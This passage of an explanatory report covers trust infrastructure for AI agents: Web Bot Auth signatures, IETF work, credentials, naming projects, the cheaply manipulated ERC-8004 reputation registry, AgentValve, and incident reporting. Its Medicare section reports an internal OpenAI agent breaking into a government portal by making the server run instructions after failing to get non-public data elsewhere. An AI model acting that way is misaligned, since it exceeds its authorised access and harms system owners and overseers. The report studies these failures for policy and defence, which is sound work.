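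The minimum signature covers the site's name but not the page, the type of request or the contents, so anyone who observes a signed request can reuse the signature on a different request to the same site until it expires. If the seller took orders this way, someone could copy the signature from a price check and use it to order 4,000 boxes. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders but not from every intermediary that handles them. An agent can also sign the page address and a fingerprint of the contents, though Meunier and Major do not require this because most automated traffic only reads pages. They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one in the example could be reused for five minutes.

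A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. The hospital group can delete the matching public key from its file, but sites that saved a copy of the file will accept the stolen key until their copy expires. Copies last 24 hours in the draft's sample file. The draft has no faster way to revoke a key.

### Who signs and who verifies

*The age of agents* (Lee, Cloudflare, August 2025) listed the first user-directed agents and browser services that Cloudflare would recognise by their signatures: ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. *Web Bot Auth*, a more recent guide from specification.website, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that publish keys. Fewer parties verify signatures. Cloudflare does so for its customers, and according to the guide, most sites will probably rely on the network company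 that delivers their pages to do it for them.

Signatures would have narrowed the Perplexity dispute without ending it. A signature from Browserbase would have identified the browser service but not the customer directing it. Meunier and Major let the customer's agent and the browser service both sign one request, but two valid signatures do not prove that the customer authorised the browser service to act.

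### The standard's status at the IETF

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF formed a working group for it on 23 October 2025. The announcement, IETF's *WG Action* (2025), set April 2026 as the target for sending a finished specification to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF standards. The group missed that target. The first working-group version was approved on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and the draft had not yet gone to the steering group by then. This version replaced a draft that Meunier and Major had submitted as individuals. The group has adopted it as its working text, but members can still change it.

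Disagreement about the group's purpose caused part of the delay. At a meeting in Montréal twelve days after the group formed, participants objected so strongly that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and returned to the problem the proposals were supposed to solve. Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity is a good proxy for its behaviour (IETF, 2025). Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without ending anonymous browsing.

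Agent identity came up in several sessions at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth group, which maintains the usual method for letting one service act for a user at another, and the WIMSE group, which works on identities for running software. Participants discussed whether an identifier refers to a program or to one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, because a website's operator may need to know which product is connecting, which copy, or only what that copy is allowed to do.

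An exploratory session called AUDIT also took place. Kühlewind had proposed the topic in May because agents that act across several services are hard to audit and hold accountable (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF had declined that first request on 6 July, according to its 2026 document of the same title.

The number of competing proposals is itself a problem. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two independent designs for authorising agents are both called AAuth. One extends OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at a different standards body, the OpenID Foundation.

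### Purpose, conduct and the person behind the agent

Verifying a signature does not tell a site the agent's purpose. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which operators state that purpose, the agent's expected request rate and the robots.txt rules it follows. Operators write these cards themselves, as they do A2A's Agent Cards. A signed card is still useful after something goes wrong, because the site can use it to show that the operator broke a promise.

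The signature is not evidence of good conduct either. The working group's charter excludes reputation tracking, and a blocked operator can register another domain for a few dollars and start again. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

Dishonest operators can leave their requests unsigned, and a site can't refuse all unsigned requests without locking out most people, whose browsers do not sign. Signatures make it harder to impersonate a known agent, but they do not expose an agent that poses as a person, as the crawler in Cloudflare's account did by pretending to be Chrome.

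The charter also limits the work to websites meant for people and excludes interfaces between agents. The hospital group's agent could sign its request for the price page under this standard, but its negotiation with the seller's agent would need a different standard.

The standard deliberately leaves out the person behind the agent, partly for privacy. Flanagan compares a record that someone visited several airline sites with a record of them asking their agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If websites could link an agent's visits to one another and to its user, they could learn far more than ordinary browsing reveals.

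Users have more privacy when more people share the same key. A large provider's signature identifies the sender of a request only as one of the provider's many users. A person who runs OpenClaw at home and signs with a key on their own domain is easy to recognise on every site they visit. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to one individual, but that advice is hard to follow for someone who does not want to rely on a large provider.

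Rescorla has proposed a rival form of authentication for bots that want to remain anonymous, and the IETF (2026) gave it 40 minutes on its July agenda, as much as the main draft. Existing cryptography can prove that a visitor belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, but a site may then find it harder to exclude a single member that misbehaves.

### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

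Critics worry that Web Bot Auth will make Cloudflare a gatekeeper that decides which agents reach many websites or customers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a post on an advocacy blog, approves of the signatures but objects to the list that Cloudflare builds on them. To be listed, operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive entries. The hospital group's agent might send a few dozen requests a week and fail the traffic requirement even if it behaved well.

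Some participants in Montréal had a similar concern. Daniel Gillmor expected the main effect to be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. He also gave the example of a consumer organisation's bot that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices or block it.

Defenders of the protocol reply that it needs no central list. Any site can fetch a key and check a signature without Cloudflare. Guerreiro and colleagues define a registry as a plain list of addresses, which anyone can host on a file server and any site can combine with its own entries. Meunier argued in Montréal that the work was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet.

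This answers the technical objection better than the commercial one. Most small businesses will keep the default setting of the company that delivers their pages, which for many is Cloudflare, and will never choose a registry themselves. An agent missing from Cloudflare's list could still prove its identity to these sites, but few would have software set up to act on the proof. Competing lists would reduce Cloudflare's power only if other large network companies used them by default.

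### Credentials and the need for an issuer

A Web Bot Auth signature links an agent to a web address, but a seller taking an order also needs evidence that the hospital group authorised the agent to buy. Two W3C standards address this. A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner can create without a central registrar, and it points to a public record containing the owner's keys. A verifiable credential is a credential in a standard format that usually uses a decentralised identifier to name its subject.

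For example, the hospital group could sign a credential stating that its purchasing agent may order medical supplies for up to $500. The agent presents the credential to the seller, whose software checks the hospital group's signature. The software also sends the agent a random number to sign. The agent's signature proves that it holds the key named in the credential and has not just copied someone else's credential.

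None of this proves that the hospital group is real. A fraudster can create an identifier, attach the hospital group's name to it and sign an identical credential. The seller therefore needs an issuer it already trusts, such as a bank, to confirm which identifier belongs to the hospital group. Reid and colleagues found that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents, and people disagree about whether governments should fill the gap. Open reputation registries are a poor substitute, since anyone can manipulate scores in one such registry, ERC-8004, for a few cents.

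Even a trusted issuer has to be able to withdraw a credential. If sellers asked the issuer about each credential, the issuer would learn which sellers each agent dealt with. In the W3C's method, the issuer publishes a list with one bit per credential, and the seller downloads the whole list and looks up the right bit. Each list has room for at least 131,072 credentials, so the issuer cannot tell which one the seller is checking. But a seller using a saved copy of the list will miss any credentials withdrawn since the download.

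Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk, but an agent negotiating for three weeks would need 504 one-hour credentials, and an outage at the issuer could stop it mid-deal. A single 30-day credential would cover the whole negotiation, but a thief could use it for up to a month at any seller that does not check for revocation.

Delegation makes withdrawal even harder. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that an agent should carry explicit delegated authority and stay distinguishable from its user, instead of logging in as that user. It treats delegated authority for highly autonomous agents as a long-term problem. Suppose the purchasing agent passes part of its mandate to a freight company's agent, which passes a smaller part to a subagent that the hospital group may not know about. If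 the hospital group cancels the original mandate, the subagent can keep booking lorries until someone checks the whole chain.

### Three projects for naming agents

Several projects aim to give agents lasting names that others can look up. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues for the Agent Name Service (ANS), which builds on the domain name system that directs browsers to websites. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes DNSid, which would also tie an agent to an existing domain name. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined the advisory council of the group behind DNSid in July 2026, a week after leaving Google. The designers of NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project, expect billions of agents to strain systems built around domain names. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar et al., 2025) proposes a small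 index that leads to signed, frequently updated facts about each agent.

| Project | Who is behind it | Basis of an agent's identity | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | GoDaddy contributed; now a Linux Foundation project | A domain name and a registered version of the software | GoDaddy sells domain names, and Sine is one of its executives |
| DNSid | Innovation Labs, a division of Identity Digital | An existing domain name with cryptographic proof | Identity Digital runs domain-name registries |
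| NANDA | MIT Media Lab | An index entry that leads to signed facts | A university project with no domain names to sell |

Domain names can be a sensible choice despite the commercial interests involved. Most businesses already have one, customers recognise some of them, and Web Bot Auth relies on them too. But the companies promoting this approach would gain if every agent needed a name, so they have less reason to draw attention to what a name cannot prove.

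Sine illustrates the difficulty with a supplier that buys the procurement agent a business uses to evaluate suppliers. The supplier keeps the agent's software and domain name but nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. According to Sine, ANS lets a business check whether an agent's owner or software has changed. That check would help if the registry recorded the sale, but it would probably miss a new instruction that the software loads from elsewhere, the way the ClawHub skill money-radar loaded its product list.

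Raskar and colleagues promise that NANDA can revoke an agent's entry in less than a second. That would be much faster than a daily download, but only for a seller that checks the index before every transaction. It would not settle who decides when to revoke an entry.

### The precedent of Let's Encrypt

Web encryption once had a similar shortage of convenient issuers. A site needs a certificate, which links its domain name to a public key, before browsers will accept an encrypted connection. Certificates usually cost money and took some effort to install, so many small sites did without them. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer whose founding backers included Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public and began issuing free certificates automatically.

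The site's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random code, which the software places at an agreed address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it takes this as evidence that the applicant controls the domain and issues a 90-day certificate, which the software renews automatically. IdenTrust, an established issuer, vouched for Let's Encrypt at the start, so browsers accepted the new issuer's certificates immediately.

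Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on sites to encrypt. From January 2017 Chrome labelled unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Let's Encrypt reported that the encrypted share of page loads rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. Free certificates and browser warnings overlapped in this period, so their effects can't be separated using these figures. They probably worked best together, because site owners could respond to the warnings without paying for a certificate.

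Part of this would carry over to agents. Web Bot Auth requires operators to serve their keys over an encrypted connection, so a hobbyist can already use a free certificate to link an agent to a domain. Large websites and network companies could push operators to sign their agents by giving signed agents faster access than other automated visitors. The web also relied on short certificate lifetimes to limit the damage from stolen keys, and Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate in February 2025.

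The pressure would be weaker, though, because a website cannot reliably tell an unsigned agent from a person, so any penalty for unsigned requests also falls on human visitors. Browsers can detect with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, and a few browser makers could warn nearly everyone at once. Those companies also decided which certificate issuers to accept, and in 2018 Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest. An identity system for agents might need gatekeepers with similar power to be enforced as effectively.

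Issuing credentials for agents would also be harder to automate. Software can check control of a domain in seconds, but it has no comparable test for whether a company will honour its agent's promises. Let's Encrypt did not need such a test because its certificates are meant to keep outsiders from reading the traffic, which they do even when the site is a fraudulent shop.

Issuing identities cheaply could even make it harder for a buyer to avoid known cheats. Web encryption improved as more sites got certificates, and one person getting a hundred did no harm. But a glove seller with a hundred free identities for its agents could abandon each one after a fraud, or use them all at once in a Sybil attack.

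## ERC-8004, an open reputation registry that can be manipulated for cents

A seller that can swap identities for free has little reason to deal honestly unless its record is worth more than what it would gain from fraud. Reputation systems are meant to make records that valuable. Buyers report how each deal went, later buyers read the reports, and a seller that cheats loses future orders. eBay and Amazon run such systems on their own sites, where they can delete fake reviews and close accounts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that reputation systems can exist in decentralised settings, but a central authority can often improve them. ERC-8004 is an attempt to run a reputation system for AI agents without a central authority.

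ERC-8004 is a voluntary standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite an entry. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. According to Singh (2026), its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It has run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and launched on two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, within days. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities were registered on blockchains by October.

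### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number linked to a file where the owner describes the agent and lists addresses for reaching it, such as an Agent Card or an MCP server. The owner can sell the entry. Feedback attaches to the number, so a buyer would also get the feedback.

Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can add feedback to the reputation registry. Each record has a number, two free-form tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details. A reviewer can mark a record as withdrawn but cannot erase it.

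The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator could put up money as a guarantee and run the same job again, or supply a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program. As of 13 May 2026, the registry was not yet in use on any of the three networks.

Suppose the hospital group's purchasing agent finds its unknown glove seller in the identity registry. It opens the linked file and checks that the listed address matches the agent it is talking to. It then requests a summary from the reputation registry, which returns the number of records and their average. The purchasing agent might require an average of at least 90. For an expensive job it could also request a validation, but rerunning a program would not show whether the gloves had arrived.

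### What the registries contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and feedback entry on the three networks up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. This group is different from the mostly Microsoft team of Xiong, Liu and colleagues.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
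| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback records from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without those records | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

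Only about 12,000 agents had both a valid file and a declared service. A declared service is an address in a file, so the number of working agents may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of entries linked to no file. On BSC, most entries had a valid file, but tens of thousands shared the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

Most of these empty entries are probably not fraudulent. Some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to their users. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 entries to separate addresses. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents a buyer could deal with.

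### How the study flagged fake reviewers

The term "Sybil attack", meaning one party posing as many, comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur. He argued that, under realistic conditions, a system cannot prevent such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. ERC-8004 identifies reviewers only by their wallets, which anyone can create for free. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by rating from another wallet.

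A new wallet is empty, however, and posting feedback costs a small network fee, so someone has to send the wallet its first funds. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. If one wallet sent reviewers B and C their first funds, and C did the same for D, all three reviewers would belong to one group.

This method can flag innocent people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same wallet. Two strangers who used that exchange would then share a first funder, and the published method makes no exception for exchanges. A platform that gives new users a little money for fees would cause the same problem. This may have happened on Base, where 669 feedback records cite real payments, nearly all made through the escrow account of a single marketplace. More than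 600 of those records came from flagged reviewers, who may have been a ring paying itself or ordinary customers with a common source of funds.

The method also misses some fakes. An attacker can avoid the flag by funding each wallet from a different exchange, and the flag doesn't cover wallets first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. In a separate analysis, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 such wallets on Base to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards.

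The share of reviewers flagged can be misleading. On BSC, the 59.2% amounts to 45 wallets, and one group of 20 wrote about three quarters of the network's feedback. On Ethereum, nearly three quarters of reviewers were flagged, but they wrote little more than a third of the feedback.

Coordinated feedback can have purposes other than promotion. Among agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, including the flagged records lowered the typical score by about ten points on BSC and Base. On Base, flagged records also covered agents with no file about as thoroughly as agents with a service. This looks more like software scoring every agent it finds than sellers buying praise. On Ethereum, flagged records raised the typical score by 7 points and reached 81% of agents with a service but only 9% of those without a file, which fits deliberate promotion better.

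### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions a score must meet before a stranger can rely on it, and conclude that ERC-8004's average meets none of them.

First, the records must measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, 730 records with values above 100 give an agent's revenue, typically around 1,600 dollars. Averaging one record of 1,600 with four ratings of 80 would give 384. Tags are supposed to keep these kinds of numbers separate, but nobody defines what each tag means. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, a high score on one network did not predict a high score on the other.

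Second, a few hostile records must not be able to move the score far. ERC-8004 calculates a plain average and accepts almost any number, up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros. Suppose the glove seller has *n* = 4 ratings with an average of *m* = 80, and the hospital group requires *τ* = 90. The single extra rating that brings the average to 90 is

(*n* + 1) × *τ* − *n* × *m* = 5 × 90 − 4 × 80 = 130

One rating of 130 is therefore enough. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the seller would need several, and the number would be

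*n* × (*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*) = 4 × 10 / 10 = 4

A cap on rating values makes long records harder to inflate, since a seller with 400 ratings averaging 80 would need 400 fake ones. Without a cap, a long record offers almost no protection. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Third, each record must reflect a real interaction. Among records with a readable supporting file, 95.4% on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and all on BSC gave no evidence of a payment or a task. Because reviewers might have left out evidence of genuine deals, Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments by Base reviewers in the format used by x402, a protocol agents use to pay for web services. They found none for 93.8% of the reviewers. This is strong evidence that most feedback did not follow an x402 purchase, but some reviewers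 may have used a free service or paid in another way.

Fourth, manipulation must cost more than it earns. Most agents had so few ratings that a single score of 100 would lift the typical one past 90, at the median cost of 0.27 to 5.5 cents shown in the table above. The four capped ratings in the glove example would cost about 1 cent on Base and 22 cents on Ethereum, which is negligible for a seller hoping to win a 400-dollar order. The median Base agent with traceable income had received 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Past income is only a rough guide to what a fraudster could gain, and at these amounts there was little to steal. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone had lost money.

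The low cost of manipulation also undermines the earlier rule that a bad record should block a purchase. On ERC-8004, a rival could block an honest seller with one very low rating. During a shortage, the hospital's agent might then reject the only firm with gloves.

### What the designers left to others

The designers, De Rossi and colleagues, expected most scoring to happen outside the blockchain, through specialised rating services, networks of auditors and insurance pools, and never intended the plain average to be a finished score. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents and says the protocol's contribution is to "make signals public and use the same schema". In the version now running, anyone who requests an average must list the reviewers to include.

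That draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and let people rate an agent only with the agent's permission. The running version has neither rule. Requiring permission again would keep out a rival's fake complaints, but a dishonest seller could give permission only to its friends.

Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to judge reviewers do not yet exist, that the tags have no fixed meaning, and that outside scorers have to start from the same unverified records. The designers are right that a public ledger of reports can be useful without providing a score. The hospital group could count only feedback from other hospitals it knows, so a thousand fake reviewers would make no difference. But this helps only if one of those hospitals has already bought from the seller, and with an unfamiliar seller, often none will have.

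Some companies and developers have started to build the missing scoring layer. Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the plain average, and QuickNode applies its own formula in its ERC-8004 explorer. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to halve the score of an agent with one feedback record and give full weight only to agents with at least 1,024. This rewards experience, but on Base someone could post 1,024 fake records for less than $3. Because the formulas differ, an agent's reputation also depends on which service a buyer consults, and the buyer has to decide which service to trust.

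### Repairs and their costs

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. The simplest is a public list that gives each tag a unit and a range, which the registry would enforce. This would keep revenue figures out of rating averages, but someone would have to maintain the list and settle disagreements about it.

A median would stop a single extreme number from dominating. If the seller's four ratings were 75, 78, 82 and 85, one rating of a million would raise the median only from 80 to 82. But four fake ratings of 100 would raise it to 92.5, so the median does no better here than the capped average against a group of fake reviewers. A limit on each reviewer's influence has the same weakness. One reviewer on Base submitted 1,181 records about a single agent, and under such a limit the same person could submit each record from a different wallet.

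Requiring proof of payment would make fake feedback harder to produce. The registry would have to check that each review refers to a real payment, because reviewers can currently write anything in the payment reference field. However, payments often cannot be matched to the agent under review, because several agents may share a wallet and the escrow arrangement sends payments to a common account without a job number. The rule would also exclude reviews of free services and reveal who buys from whom. A seller could still pay itself through a fake buyer and lose only the fees.

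Stakes would put more of the reviewer's money at risk. A reviewer would deposit a sum and lose it if someone successfully disputed the feedback, so four fake ratings with a 50-dollar stake each would tie up 200 dollars. This works only if someone can decide disputes fairly, and on an open network it is unclear who that would be. Honest buyers would also have to lock up money, and some might avoid criticising a seller that was likely to dispute the review. Another option, giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more, would favour large customers.

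The most direct defence against Sybil attacks is to count principals instead of wallets, so that each person or company has one vote however many agents or wallets it controls. In the glove example, the seller's four ratings of 100 would count as one, and the capped average would rise only from 80 to 84. To identify which wallets belong to the same principal, the registry could group them by their source of funds, which would repeat the errors described above, or it could require a verified identity.

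For people, the verification could be proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a distinct human without necessarily revealing which one. A reviewer would use a credential to compute a code that is always the same for that person and that rated agent. A second review of the agent by the same person would produce the same code, so the registry could reject it without learning who wrote it. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes this kind of protection against double use as a layer on top of ERC-8004.

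This would again require a trusted issuer, one that gives each person only one credential. A company, such as a hospital group, would need a different check because it is not a person. People could also rent out their credentials. If four of them charged 5 dollars each, the fake ratings would cost 20 dollars instead of about a cent, which would deter small frauds but not large ones.

### Agents that prefer to pass on praise

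Even if fake reviewers were removed, it would still be unclear how well honest agents report. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulations of three situations where agents can gain by cheating, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and an investment game. After each encounter, agents recorded an opinion of their partner in words and as a number from −1 to 1. They could then gossip about that partner and decide whether to deal with it again. Cooperation collapsed without this system, but with it the agents kept cooperating and isolated those that exploited others.

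The agents preferred sharing praise to sharing criticism, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human behaviour. If purchasing agents did the same, a fraudulent seller's first victim might never warn the second. Summaries could make this worse, since Reid and colleagues reported a similar bias.

These results show that reputation can help when each agent has a stable identity. In the system's formal description, a listener forms its opinion of an agent from the gossip and its own earlier opinion, without considering the gossiper's reputation. A group of fake agents could probably exploit this by praising one another.

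### AgentValve's limit on losses

AgentValve assumes that fake identities will exist and limits how much money they can take. Zhang and colleagues replace the public score with a network of trust links, each of which carries a maximum amount of money. A buyer can pay a stranger only if one or more chains of links connect them and together have enough unused capacity to cover the payment. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports the outcome. After good feedback, it frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the price paid. After bad feedback, it permanently removes the reserved capacity.

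In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two links of 10 units each lead from honest agents to a fraudster. The fraudster creates four fake agents and gives them links of 1,000 units to one another. Every payment from an honest agent to the fraudster or the fakes must still cross one of the two original links, so the honest agents can together have at most 20 units at risk at any moment. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any number of fakes. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk did not grow, while under two simpler rules based on counting feedback it rose in proportion to the number of identities.

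New sellers have no links, so they buy their first ones with a non-refundable fee, which gets them equal capacity from a trusted starting agent. A fraudster would have to spend 400 dollars to be able to steal 400, but an honest newcomer would also have to pay 400 dollars to enter the market.

The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to the total over time. A seller that completed honest 400-dollar orders for five hospitals would gain 2,000 dollars of new capacity and could then cheat all five at once. If a buyer reports nothing before the deadline, the system frees the capacity as though the outcome had been neutral. A seller whose gloves were due after the deadline could therefore take the money and use the same capacity again. Dishonest buyers can also do damage by leaving bad feedback for good service. If chains could have up to six links, a buyer could destroy up to 5 dollars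 of honest agents' capacity for every dollar it had paid to honest sellers.

Approving a typical payment would cost about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is reasonable for a 400-dollar order but not for a purchase of a few cents. The lack of trust links is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried to route payments of at most about 12 dollars. Only half went through, even with the loosest limits on routes, though all did in a much denser artificial network. The protection therefore works best where many participants have already traded with each other, and a hospital looking for an unfamiliar supplier during a shortage might find no route.

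AgentValve also needs someone to choose the trusted starting agents, and its guarantee assumes that they are honest. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, another proposed standard, lets each agent endorse others or refuse to rely on them, so agents don't need a shared set of starting agents. Software then looks for a path of endorsements from the buyer to the seller, and the buyer's own refusal overrides other agents' endorsements. A buyer that has endorsed nobody has no path, so the hospital group would still have to decide whom to trust first.

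## The Medicare portal breach, the 2010 flash crash and who can report or halt a failure

AgentValve's limits cap what a dishonest counterparty can take, but they do not warn others or stop a failure that is already spreading. Someone still has to notice the failure, tell the people it affects and have the power to halt it. In 2026 OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website. In 2010 an American exchange was able to interrupt a spiral of automated selling within minutes because every order passed through its computers.

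### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

The agent, an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, it broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

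According to OpenAI's later email to the agency, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or kept its access. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

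OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message in a daily sweep about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email, and 92 days after the breach itself. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the problem and another 29 to report it.

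The email's subject line may have contributed to the government's nine-day delay. It described a "security vulnerability", so staff first checked whether the flaw was real and confirmed on 15 September that it was. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that uncertainty about whether this incident was new delayed discussion of its wider implications.

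### A duty to report that did not yet exist

Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information that they hold, and operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents, some within 12 hours. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach, so neither clearly covered a developer whose agent had entered someone else's server. PM&C has only now recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents.

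The government first ordered departments to review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. Developers would have to report incidents to the government quickly and allow independent checks of their models, or face significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so these duties are not yet in force.

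Two of the recommendations are in tension. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes one that would explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, and another that would consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's AI model. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report. The two can coexist if the law punishes concealment more severely than a promptly reported incident, but the government has not published a draft that settles this.

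One company ran the agent behind the breach and could have stopped it at any moment if someone had been watching, so this was not a population-scale failure. Services Australia lacked information that only OpenAI had. In the flash crash, by contrast, everyone could see the price falling, and the problem was who could interrupt it.

### Four and a half minutes in May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) that tracks an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and there were fewer buy orders than usual.

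| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had bought some of the contracts, sell about 2,000 of them |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses trading for five seconds |
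| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. The fund's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new investors had arrived to buy.

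A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can get. Suppose other investors trade *V*₀ contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each contract from the program *k* times. The volume then settles at

*V* = *V*₀ / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + *k*))

With *V*₀ = 10,000 and no reselling, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With four resales it sells about 1,640, and with eight it sells about 4,740. Above roughly ten resales, the volume keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

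The flash crash did not require any high-frequency trader to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) studied the exchange's records of individual transactions and found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days. In this account, they did not start the crash, but their normal behaviour made it worse. The causes are still disputed. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, over large sell orders he had placed that day without intending to carry them out. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered. Authorities took almost five years to identify him publicly, even though the exchange had a record of every order.

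### What the pause stopped and what it missed

CME's software stops matching orders when the next trades would move the price too far, but it still accepts new orders. According to the official report, selling pressure eased during the five-second pause and buyers returned. The fund's program then sold about 40,000 more contracts while the price rose, which suggests that the spiral had caused much of the fall. The timing is strong evidence that the pause caused the recovery, though a single episode cannot prove it.

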